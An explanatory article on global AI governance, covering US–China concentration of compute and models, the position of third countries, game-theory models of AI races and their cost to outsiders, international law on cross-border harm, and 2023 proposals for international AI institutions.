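# Global governance of AI as a shared responsibility beyond the US–China rivalry

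## The two leading AI powers and everyone else

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the efforts of states, companies and international bodies to understand the technology, set rules for it and share its benefits across borders. The United States and China hold most of the world's advanced AI capacity, and each treats the other as its main competitor. All other states are third countries in that contest. Some make parts that neither leader can do without, others buy finished systems, and many have had little to do with AI so far. AI systems reach nearly all of these countries, but a small number of firms decide how to train the models, which safeguards to build in and who may use them. Much of the debate over global governance is about how much say third countries should have in those decisions, and how they could get it from two rivals that fear losing ground to each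 other.

### Frontier models and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program, translate and analyse data, whereas older AI systems typically did one job, such as reading mammograms. To train a model, developers use software that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Later rounds of training shape how it answers and acts. The set of frontier models changes every few months.

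The largest cost is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gathered public data on the big installations, or clusters. The leading cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It held 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. The hardware cost and power demand of leading clusters had both doubled about every year since 2019. If that continued, the leading cluster of 2030 would need two million chips, nine gigawatts (the output of nine nuclear reactors) and $200 billion, which is more than most national economies produce in a year. Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and money could probably be found, and that electricity would run short first.

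Building a frontier model also takes data and skilled people. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, in runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose such details for their largest models. Engineers who can manage a run of that size are scarce. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed, identifies existing frontier models as another input, because developers increasingly use them to produce the next ones. This puts latecomers at a disadvantage, since a country without a frontier model lacks one of the tools for making one.

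A company can keep a trained model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and sell access through an interface that it can monitor and switch off. It can also release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the company's permission. A third country can run such a model on its own machines, keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to local languages, and no foreign supplier can later withdraw it. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open, because rebuilding it also requires the training data and code. Stanford HAI recorded the release terms of 95 models from 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of them.

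### How concentrated AI is

The figures officials now quote most come from the UN Scientific Panel's July 2026 report. The panel put the United States' share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75%, China's at 15% and the rest of the world's at 10%. It also found that institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries. Private companies made 91% of these models.

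The compute shares come from Pilz and colleagues and describe March 2025, more than a year before the panel published. The "500 largest known" clusters are the roughly 500 for which they could find public information, and they estimated that these made up only 10–20% of world capacity. The dataset included about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and it probably covered governments better than companies, because governments publish more. In a sample like this, a single machine can greatly affect the totals. Measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, Colossus alone accounted for almost a quarter of the American total of 850,000, which was more than all the Chinese clusters in the dataset combined (110,000). The European Union had 50,000.

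Pilz and colleagues nevertheless considered the country shares robust, having checked them against other data, and a later estimate by a different method supports the American share. The research organisation Epoch AI traced AI chips through customs records and domestic production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, nearly double the panel's figure. The American share of around three-quarters therefore looks firm, but how the rest divides between China and third countries is much less certain.

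These shares are based on where data centres are located, not on who owns or uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American companies therefore own or help manage some of the data centres in third countries. The largest project outside the United States in a list that Epoch AI compiled in 2025 is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate in partnership with American firms. Users can also be in a different country from the chips they use. A laboratory in Nairobi, for example, can rent chips in Virginia over the internet for as long as the provider and the American government allow it.

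The model count depends on the judgement of Epoch AI's staff, who select notable models for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. A model whose authors work in two countries can count twice, and a small research model counts as much as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The panel credits its numbers to Stanford HAI, whose published figures for 2025 are lower: 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, the next country on the list. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models, which may explain the gap. In either version, the United States leads China by about five to three in models, compared with five to one or more in compute. How far China trails therefore depends heavily on the measure, whereas third countries together account for little more than a tenth on both of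 the panel's counts.

Neither count includes the supply chain, where third countries matter far more. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of those used for AI. The United Nations panel reports that each of the three has 80% or more of the world market for its step. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres, although it began production for this market in the United States in 2025. The American lead in compute therefore depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology abroad, keep the best chips and chip-making machines from China. Epoch AI expected Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips,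 to turn out less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Kinds of third country

"The rest of the world" lumps together places with very different interests.

The chip suppliers are the Netherlands and Taiwan, along with South Korea and Japan, whose firms make memory chips, materials and equipment. They can hurt both leading powers by withholding what they make. But each controls only a step or two of a long supply chain and needs customers at the end of it. The Netherlands' monopoly on lithography machines, for example, does not give it a frontier model. Taiwan also has no seat at the United Nations, and so no vote in any institution the UN creates.

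Middle powers have enough wealth, technology or market size to influence AI rules, but not to match the two leaders. The rich ones include Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, along with South Korea and Japan, which are also among the suppliers. They are spending heavily. In Europe and Central Asia, the number of AI clusters with state backing rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, according to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of these clusters are small, as the European Union's share of compute shows. Europe also runs much of its computing on American cloud services. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) says American firms and officials are pressing such countries to choose between American and Chinese technology. It expects Europe's cloud dependence to last and advises middle powers to work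 out where independence is realistic instead of seeking it everywhere.

India and Brazil represent the large developing states, with big domestic markets and governments that have run digital projects for hundreds of millions of people. Chatham House points to their digital identity and payment systems, which they built for a fraction of what rich countries had spent on digitisation. They have less experience building AI models. By 2025, Epoch AI's list of model releases, which includes minor ones, had 1,618 entries for the United States and 849 for China, against 21 for South Asia, most of them Indian, and 2 for Latin America and the Caribbean. Stanford HAI, which published these totals, warns that they understate regions where developers document their work less systematically. India's position may improve because the conglomerate Reliance has planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat.

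Many small states have few chips, few AI specialists, and regulators with almost no technical staff. Most belong to the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that also includes India and Brazil. More of these small states are now writing national AI strategies. Emerging economies produced over half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024, and Ethiopia, Ghana, Nepal and Jamaica are among the countries with recent ones. A published strategy shows what a government intends to do, but it is little evidence that the government has the means to do it. Epoch AI's list omits small models that researchers have built for African languages, such as AfriBERTa and EthioLLM, so the smallest producers are somewhat more active than the statistics suggest.

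The AI divide is the gap between these countries and the leaders in the capacity to use, build, test and govern AI. The United Nations panel emphasizes the last three. It argues that a country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may have access to AI but still lose practical control over the standards and safeguards that come with it.

### What "governance" can mean

People who call for global AI governance may want different things. Some want shared science, meaning a common, trusted account of what AI can do and what harm it may cause. Others want rules, from voluntary principles to binding law. Governance can also mean testing, in which someone other than the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, or access, which includes help with compute, training and data for countries that lack them. The most demanding form is a limit on development itself, such as a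 ban on certain systems or a pause in training more powerful ones.

Proposals for governing AI differ in how much they require of the two leading powers. Other countries could set up a scientific panel or a training fund without the United States or China, though less well. A limit on frontier development would mean very little unless both countries kept to it, and other states would want some way to check that they did. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, recommends a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards and a fund for poorer countries. It treats monitoring and enforcement as more difficult. People the body consulted said that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such powers over AI as a technology.

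Safety and access can conflict, most plainly in open-weight models. The local control and protection from foreign shutdown that attract third countries also let criminal groups remove the safeguards and work unobserved. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none". Closed models do better, though the panel calls their protections insufficient too, and users abroad have no control over them. The panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models in any case. Governments concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse may welcome such restrictions, while those concerned mainly with development may see a rich-country monopoly presented as a safety measure.

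The two aims do not always conflict. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards designed around American habits may miss mobile-money fraud in East Africa. Finding such faults requires local testers with access to the models. The panel also judges the Global South more vulnerable to AI misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. Developing countries therefore have their own interest in safety as well as in a larger supply of AI.

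### The 118 countries

One number turns up again and again in arguments about who gets a say: 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, stand outside the main discussions of AI governance. It goes back to the advisory body's report of September 2024. The United Nations body took seven international initiatives from outside the UN system and checked which governments had endorsed or joined each:

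- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and those of the G20 group of large economies (both 2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a statement by ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies (2023)
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

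Only the seven G7 members were party to all of them. The 118 countries that were party to none included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

The count of 118 countries that took part in no initiative depends on which initiatives the advisory body sampled. Only countries taking part in the G7 can sign its statements, so the figure partly measures membership of groups that existed long before the AI boom. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, the only texts it regarded as open to the whole world. Had it included them, the count would have been close to zero. It also excluded regional initiatives, such as those led by the African Union. Still, a few rich states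 took part in all seven sampled initiatives, which span several regions, while most African states took part in none.

The UN Scientific Panel repeated the number in the present tense in July 2026, crediting a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency and without mentioning the seven initiatives. Participation had widened by then. In February 2026, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in India, according to RPC's *Part 4*, a law firm's overview of AI regulation around the world. On 6 and 7 July the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, 2026). The scientists who presented their findings there came from every region and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026). A second session is due in New York in May 2027.

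None of this provides a replacement for the figure of 118, because having a seat at a UN meeting is an easier test to meet than endorsing a text. But it does change what exclusion means. In 2024 the complaint was that most developing countries had not been invited. In 2026 the United Nations panel complained mainly that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model or take a meaningful part in governing one.

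## Why a race concerns countries outside it: the argument to 2022

A disaster caused by a frontier AI model would also harm countries that lack the staff to assess such models. The argument that this entitles those countries to a say began in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers first explained why rivals in an AI race might take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Their early game-theory models included only the racers, but the same reasoning gives a stronger result when the rest of the world is included.

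### The race model of 2013

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. The paper models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

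The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

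Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the width of the range of possible capabilities, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, the probability of disaster rises by ε. The gain, ε*se*/µ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

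The table shows the risks calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when µ is 1. At that value, a team can make up even the largest gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

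In this model, more teams mean more danger, because a team with only a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by cutting safety. Enmity between teams adds to the danger by making defeat worse. Information about the teams' capabilities also adds to it, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a team that wins with a lead of 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

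Risk falls as µ grows, since cutting corners then gains a team relatively little. Extra teams can even lower the risk if µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a big field. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also recognised that keeping capabilities secret, which seemed safer under their result, would make trust harder to build.

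### Objections to the model

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, although luck plays a large part in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaced that rule with one in which a better score only improves a state's odds. States that learn they are far apart then compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is safer than private information in this model unless small leads almost decide the race. The finding that knowledge is dangerous therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In the case of the atomic bomb, ignorance did harm. The United States hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would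 fail.

The theorists also assumed that teams weigh their choices rationally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a race game where unsafe choices raised the risk of disaster. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to be more careful when ahead. Volunteers in a game are weak evidence about governments, but the players behaved roughly as the theorists assumed.

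Theorists disagree about whether a great enough shared danger would stop a race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it would not, because fear that the rival will deploy first dominates however large the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that a high enough risk rules out permanent racing. They modelled two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time, and thought the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint became harder to sustain when the firms could hide new capabilities for a while. Whether a shared danger restrains rivals therefore depends a good deal on what they can see of each other, which the models alone cannot establish for two governments.

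A more basic objection is that the United States and China are not racing to one finish line. The Washington think tank CNAS predicted many AI races in *The Algorithms of August* (2018), because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Arbel and Tokson add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a lead seldom lasts. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. The main exception would be an AI that could improve itself, since its owner's lead might compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

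The two governments also appear to want different things. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI throughout factories, hospitals and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports much the same view from a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo. By contrast, Chan said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that American laboratories are racing one another towards AGI.

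This is a good objection to the idea that two states are racing for a single prize. It does less to show that nobody will cut corners, because companies can race inside one country and governments can act on a mistaken belief in a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries risks of its own. In Arbel and Tokson's account of how these could arise, each side sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, which seems to confirm the original fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

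### Adding the countries outside the race

The 2013 model counts only the teams' own losses. In another early model, *To regulate or not* (2019), disaster strikes only the player that ignored safety. Real hazards can spread much further. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues' calculations made this look very improbable, and the United States went ahead with its test. If Teller had been right, people in neutral countries would also have died, though they had no part in the decision.

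A hypothetical example shows the difference that outsiders' losses make. Two states, A and B, compete to develop a powerful AI system. Each values victory at 100 and would lose 100 in a disaster, while all other countries together would lose 500. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts safety work, its chance rises to 60%. Each state that cuts safety work adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. The calculations leave out the risk that remains even when both states are careful, because it is the same in every case.

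| Who cuts safety | State A | State B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A | 55 | 35 | −25 |
| Only B | 35 | 55 | −25 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | −50 |

If B is careful, A gets 55 by cutting corners and 50 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 40 by doing the same and 35 by being careful. A therefore cuts corners whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 40 each instead of 50. Outsiders, who had no choice to make, lose 50, more than twice the racers' combined loss of 20.

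The result depends on the invented numbers. If victory were worth less than 50, the extra chance of winning would not outweigh the extra danger and neither state would cut safety, so doubts about whether the race has a finish line matter. The states would also keep their safety measures if each gave outsiders' losses just over a fifth of the weight it gives its own. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar point that the firms in their model would find it easier to slow down if they took any account of losses to society.

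Now suppose A and B agree not to cut. Such deals may be possible without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But a deal that suits both racers may still be too weak for everyone else. Say a further precaution would cost each racer 3 and lower the remaining risk by 2 percentage points. Together the two states have 200 at stake, so they would gain 4 at a cost of 6 and would decline. The whole world has 700 at stake and would gain 14. The precaution is worth taking for the world as a whole, but two governments that consider only their own interests will never take it, even if they cooperate.

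A newer model has the same gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three laboratories that race with three that follow the common rule best for them jointly. In its illustrative scenario, the racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous phase of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the phase lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and did not estimate it. Even the common rule does not account for losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes or for consumers' gains.

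In the invented example, the outsiders could persuade the racers to take the precaution by helping to pay for it. The precaution saves the outsiders 10, and its cost to the racers exceeds their own benefit by 2. If the outsiders contributed 4, A and B would each be 1 better off and the outsiders 6 better off. This would be difficult in practice. If the outsiders were 100 countries with 5 at stake each, each would gain only 0.1 from the precaution, too little to justify paying alone, and would be tempted to let the others pay. They would need some institution to collect the money.

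They would also need to specify what the money is for. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that making a risky technology safer can tempt states to deploy it sooner, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Funding general safety research might therefore speed up deployment. Paying for a particular precaution carries less of this risk, provided someone can confirm that the racers took it. Outsiders also stand to gain from AI, so they would be right to refuse if the precaution delayed new medicines or cheaper services worth more than 10 to them.

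### What "shared responsibility" can mean in law

Asking potential victims to pay for their own protection also seems unfair, and international law starts instead from a long-standing duty of states to prevent serious harm to other countries. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes that had drifted from a smelter into the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that states must not knowingly let anyone use their territory to violate the rights of others. In 1996 the court declared that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment beyond their borders (quoted in Institut de Droit International, 2023).

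The duty requires due diligence, meaning the care one could reasonably expect of a government in that position, rather than a guarantee that no harm occurs. Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *‘Handle with Care’*, a chapter they wrote in 2021, that this standard already covers the design, development and use of AI. It applies regardless of who causes the harm, which matters because private companies build nearly all frontier models. They think the standard may require measures such as impact assessments, testing, human oversight and regulation.

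The duty applies most plausibly to specific, foreseeable harm. If a government knew that people on its territory were using AI to attack a neighbour's hospitals and did nothing, the older cases would be close precedents. The duty is harder to apply to a race, because at first outsiders face only a higher chance of disaster. The ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change somewhat strengthens their case. According to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, the court held that the required care rises with the likelihood and gravity of the harm, and that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of risk. By analogy, a government could not excuse inaction on AI merely because experts disagree about how likely a disaster is.

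Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that every state has an obligation to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They derive this obligation from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, so their conclusion is better read as a proposal for what the law should be than as settled law.

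Much of the law on cross-border harm also developed in response to pollution. According to a United Nations history, the UN's International Law Commission took up harm from lawful activities in 1978 and completed principles for allocating the losses in 2006. Its 2001 articles on prevention cover only harm caused through physical consequences, so they might apply to a failed power grid but probably not to a manipulated election. Compensation is another weak point. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that legal scholars and institutions have done too little to settle who is liable for AI harm that crosses borders. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so a third country could not normally take either to court over an AI race.

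Climate law offers another meaning of shared responsibility. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states must help protect the climate, but those that have contributed more to the problem and can better afford to act must do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for cutting emissions only for developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country submits a climate plan, but developed countries are still expected to lead and provide finance.

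No general rule extends this principle to AI, so states would have to write it into a new agreement. It would suit such an agreement in some respects. The United States and China create most of the danger from frontier development and have most of the means to reduce it. Poorer states could contribute in smaller ways, for instance by reporting incidents or testing models in their own languages. But climate negotiators can measure past emissions in tonnes, and AI risk has no comparable unit. The climate convention's lists also count China among the developing states, whereas any sensible division of duties over frontier AI would group it with the United States.

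Technology transfer fits the comparison with climate change even less well. Rich countries reduce the common danger when they help poor ones install solar panels. Helping more countries train frontier models might add racers, which makes disaster more likely in most versions of the 2013 model. Helping countries use and test AI carries less of that risk.

### The early principles

Meanwhile, governments were agreeing on general standards for AI. On 22 May 2019, OECD members and several other countries adopted principles that call for AI to be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. The G20, which includes China, endorsed a version of them the following month. The principles were not binding, but *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes them as the baseline that national strategies had come to use by 2024.

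In June 2020, 14 countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI to turn such principles into practical projects. The United States joined, but China did not. The partnership's expert groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that calls for impact assessments and opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. China was among those states, but the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

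These texts concern how people should build and use AI. A developer that followed them might well be more careful, and outsiders would benefit. But under them, each country should behave well whatever its rivals do, and in the invented example a careful state gets 35 against a careless one. The texts do not limit the pace of development or make one state's restraint conditional on another's, and a government that did hold back had no agreed way to check whether its rival was doing the same.

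## Designs for international AI institutions, 2023–2024

The AI principles that governments adopted between 2019 and 2021 gave them no way to hold one another to their commitments. In 2023 researchers began designing institutions that might do this, as well as share scientific knowledge and widen access to AI. Most of the designs are modeled on existing bodies for climate science, civil aviation, nuclear energy or particle physics. Whether such a body could work for AI depends partly on how many states must take part, a problem economists had studied for decades in other fields.

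### How many states a task needs

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from using. A global public good, such as the end of smallpox, benefits every country, including those that paid nothing towards it. Each government is therefore tempted to "free-ride", or let others pay. Inside a country, the state can overcome this problem with taxes and laws. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that there is no world government to do the same among countries. An international arrangement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must be better off keeping to it than leaving.

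Barrett classified global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. Some depend on the single best effort. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe. Others depend on the total effort, as with greenhouse gases, where avoiding a tonne of emissions in Chile helps as much as avoiding a tonne in Japan. The rest depend on the weakest participant, as with eradicating a disease, which survives if even one country fails to eliminate it.

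Safety research depends mostly on the best single effort, because a method for making AI models reliable needs to be discovered only once. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, put the technical problem of controlling superhuman AI in this class. Under Barrett's condition, the country that gains most from such a good has reason to pay for it alone whenever its value to that country exceeds its cost. If a research programme costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion to the United States, the United States could sensibly fund it without help. If the programme cost $30 billion and was worth $50 billion to all countries together, it would still be worth having, but several countries would need to share the bill.

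Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that the great powers may be a "privileged group" with enough at stake to provide safety whatever others do. However, safety research can also make models more capable, so a government may want to keep the results secret. And a discovery protects people only where developers use it, which one country cannot ensure alone.

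Shared monitoring depends more on the total effort. If many countries report AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks and failed safeguards, they can spot patterns that none would see alone, and losing one small country's reports does limited damage. But governments may prefer to hide embarrassing incidents. China hid the outbreak of the lung disease SARS in 2002–2003, and the international health rules of the time did not require it to report the outbreak because they covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. China's failure to report mattered so much because the disease had started there. Reports from the United States and China would be just as important for AI, since most frontier models come from those two countries.

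Preventing misuse comes closest to a weakest-participant problem. Suppose ten countries have companies that can build a dangerous model, and nine of them require safeguards. If a company in the tenth releases such a model with open weights and no safeguards, criminals in all ten can download it. Countries without such companies cannot undermine the safeguards in this way, so not every country needs to take part, though more will need to as training becomes cheaper. Barrett doubted that treaties suit this kind of good, because a treaty binds only the states that choose to join. In a later book he listed universal minimum standards, UN Security Council resolutions and customary law as alternatives.

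The same book also describes goods that exist only while countries refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts placed restraint in an AI race in this category, where enforcement is difficult. Barrett's work suggests that enforcement is easier among a few countries. The United States and Canada, for example, can each credibly threaten to resume polluting the Great Lakes if the other does. In a large group, retaliating against one defector also harms the retaliators and everyone else, so the remaining members tend to keep cooperating without it. Other countries did this when they implemented the Kyoto Protocol after the United States had declined to join.

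This is a reason to start an agreement on frontier AI with the few states that have leading developers. But a bargain that serves only those states would include too few precautions for everyone else, as the numerical example of two racers and the outsiders showed.

The phrase "global public good" has since become a political slogan as well as an economic term. Scientists meeting in Venice called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Blomquist and colleagues warn that making everybody responsible may make the companies and states with the most power to act feel less responsible. They also warn that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries' development.

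### The proposals of 2023

Two papers from the summer of 2023 shaped much of the later discussion. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) described a fifth, the International AI Organization (IAIO), in more detail. Three people contributed to both papers. The contributors were mostly academics, but some worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which such institutions would affect.

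| Body | What it would do | Who would join | What members would gain | Position of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the science of AI's benefits and risks | States from all regions, with scientists leading the technical work | A common account of the evidence | Could use its published findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Either all states or a smaller group of frontier or like-minded states | Help with regulation, and possibly access to AI or compute | Might face limits on selling AI to members |
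| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it | Governments and companies, possibly without states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends | Affordable models, training and infrastructure | Would get no models through it |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | Governments and laboratories most concerned about risk, then a wider group | Shared computing power and cheap licences for inventions | Could use published safety findings |
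| IAIO | Certify that countries regulate civilian AI adequately | A small founding group, then other states | Trade in AI products and chips | Could not sell AI-based goods to members, and might be unable to buy chips |

The IAIO would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would agree on minimum standards, and each would then write them into its own law. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, governments would license any model whose training took more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed firm, and would have to report customers that trained frontier models. The IAIO would audit each country's laws and its ability to enforce them.

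Members would penalize uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included those countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Punishing a rule-breaker usually also harms the punisher, so governments tend to leave it to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so the bans would apply unless governments made an effort to change the rules. The departure of one large market could still lead others to drop the bans.

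A country with no technical regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect its firms and help draft its rules. For much of the Global South, having the IAIO do inspections would be far cheaper than building an agency. But these countries would join under pressure, because they could lose both chips and customers if they stayed out, and the standards would come largely from the founding states. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in their short summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that "just a few major players" might be enough to begin.

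The full report recommends a governing board with seats for countries that have no frontier developers. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by comparison, reserves seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. Without reserved seats, a leading state might not join, but if leading states dominated the board, other countries would have less reason to trust its standards.

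The scheme does not cover AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected states to agree on civilian AI sooner, and hoped that doing so would give them practice for military arms control. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but a company can sell the same general-purpose model to a bank and a defence ministry, so the line between civilian and military AI is much less clear than the plan requires.

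### Climate science, aviation and particle physics as models

The Commission on Frontier AI would follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research but does not do experiments. Government representatives and scientists approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, and any change has to agree with the underlying scientific report. This slow procedure makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later.

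The IPCC relies on a large body of published science. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers for a recent assessment. In 2023, there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and companies held much of the relevant evidence privately. Experts also disagreed about basic matters, such as whether AI could cause human extinction. A commission with members from every region would have more legitimacy, but might find it harder to agree on anything useful. Ho and colleagues thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

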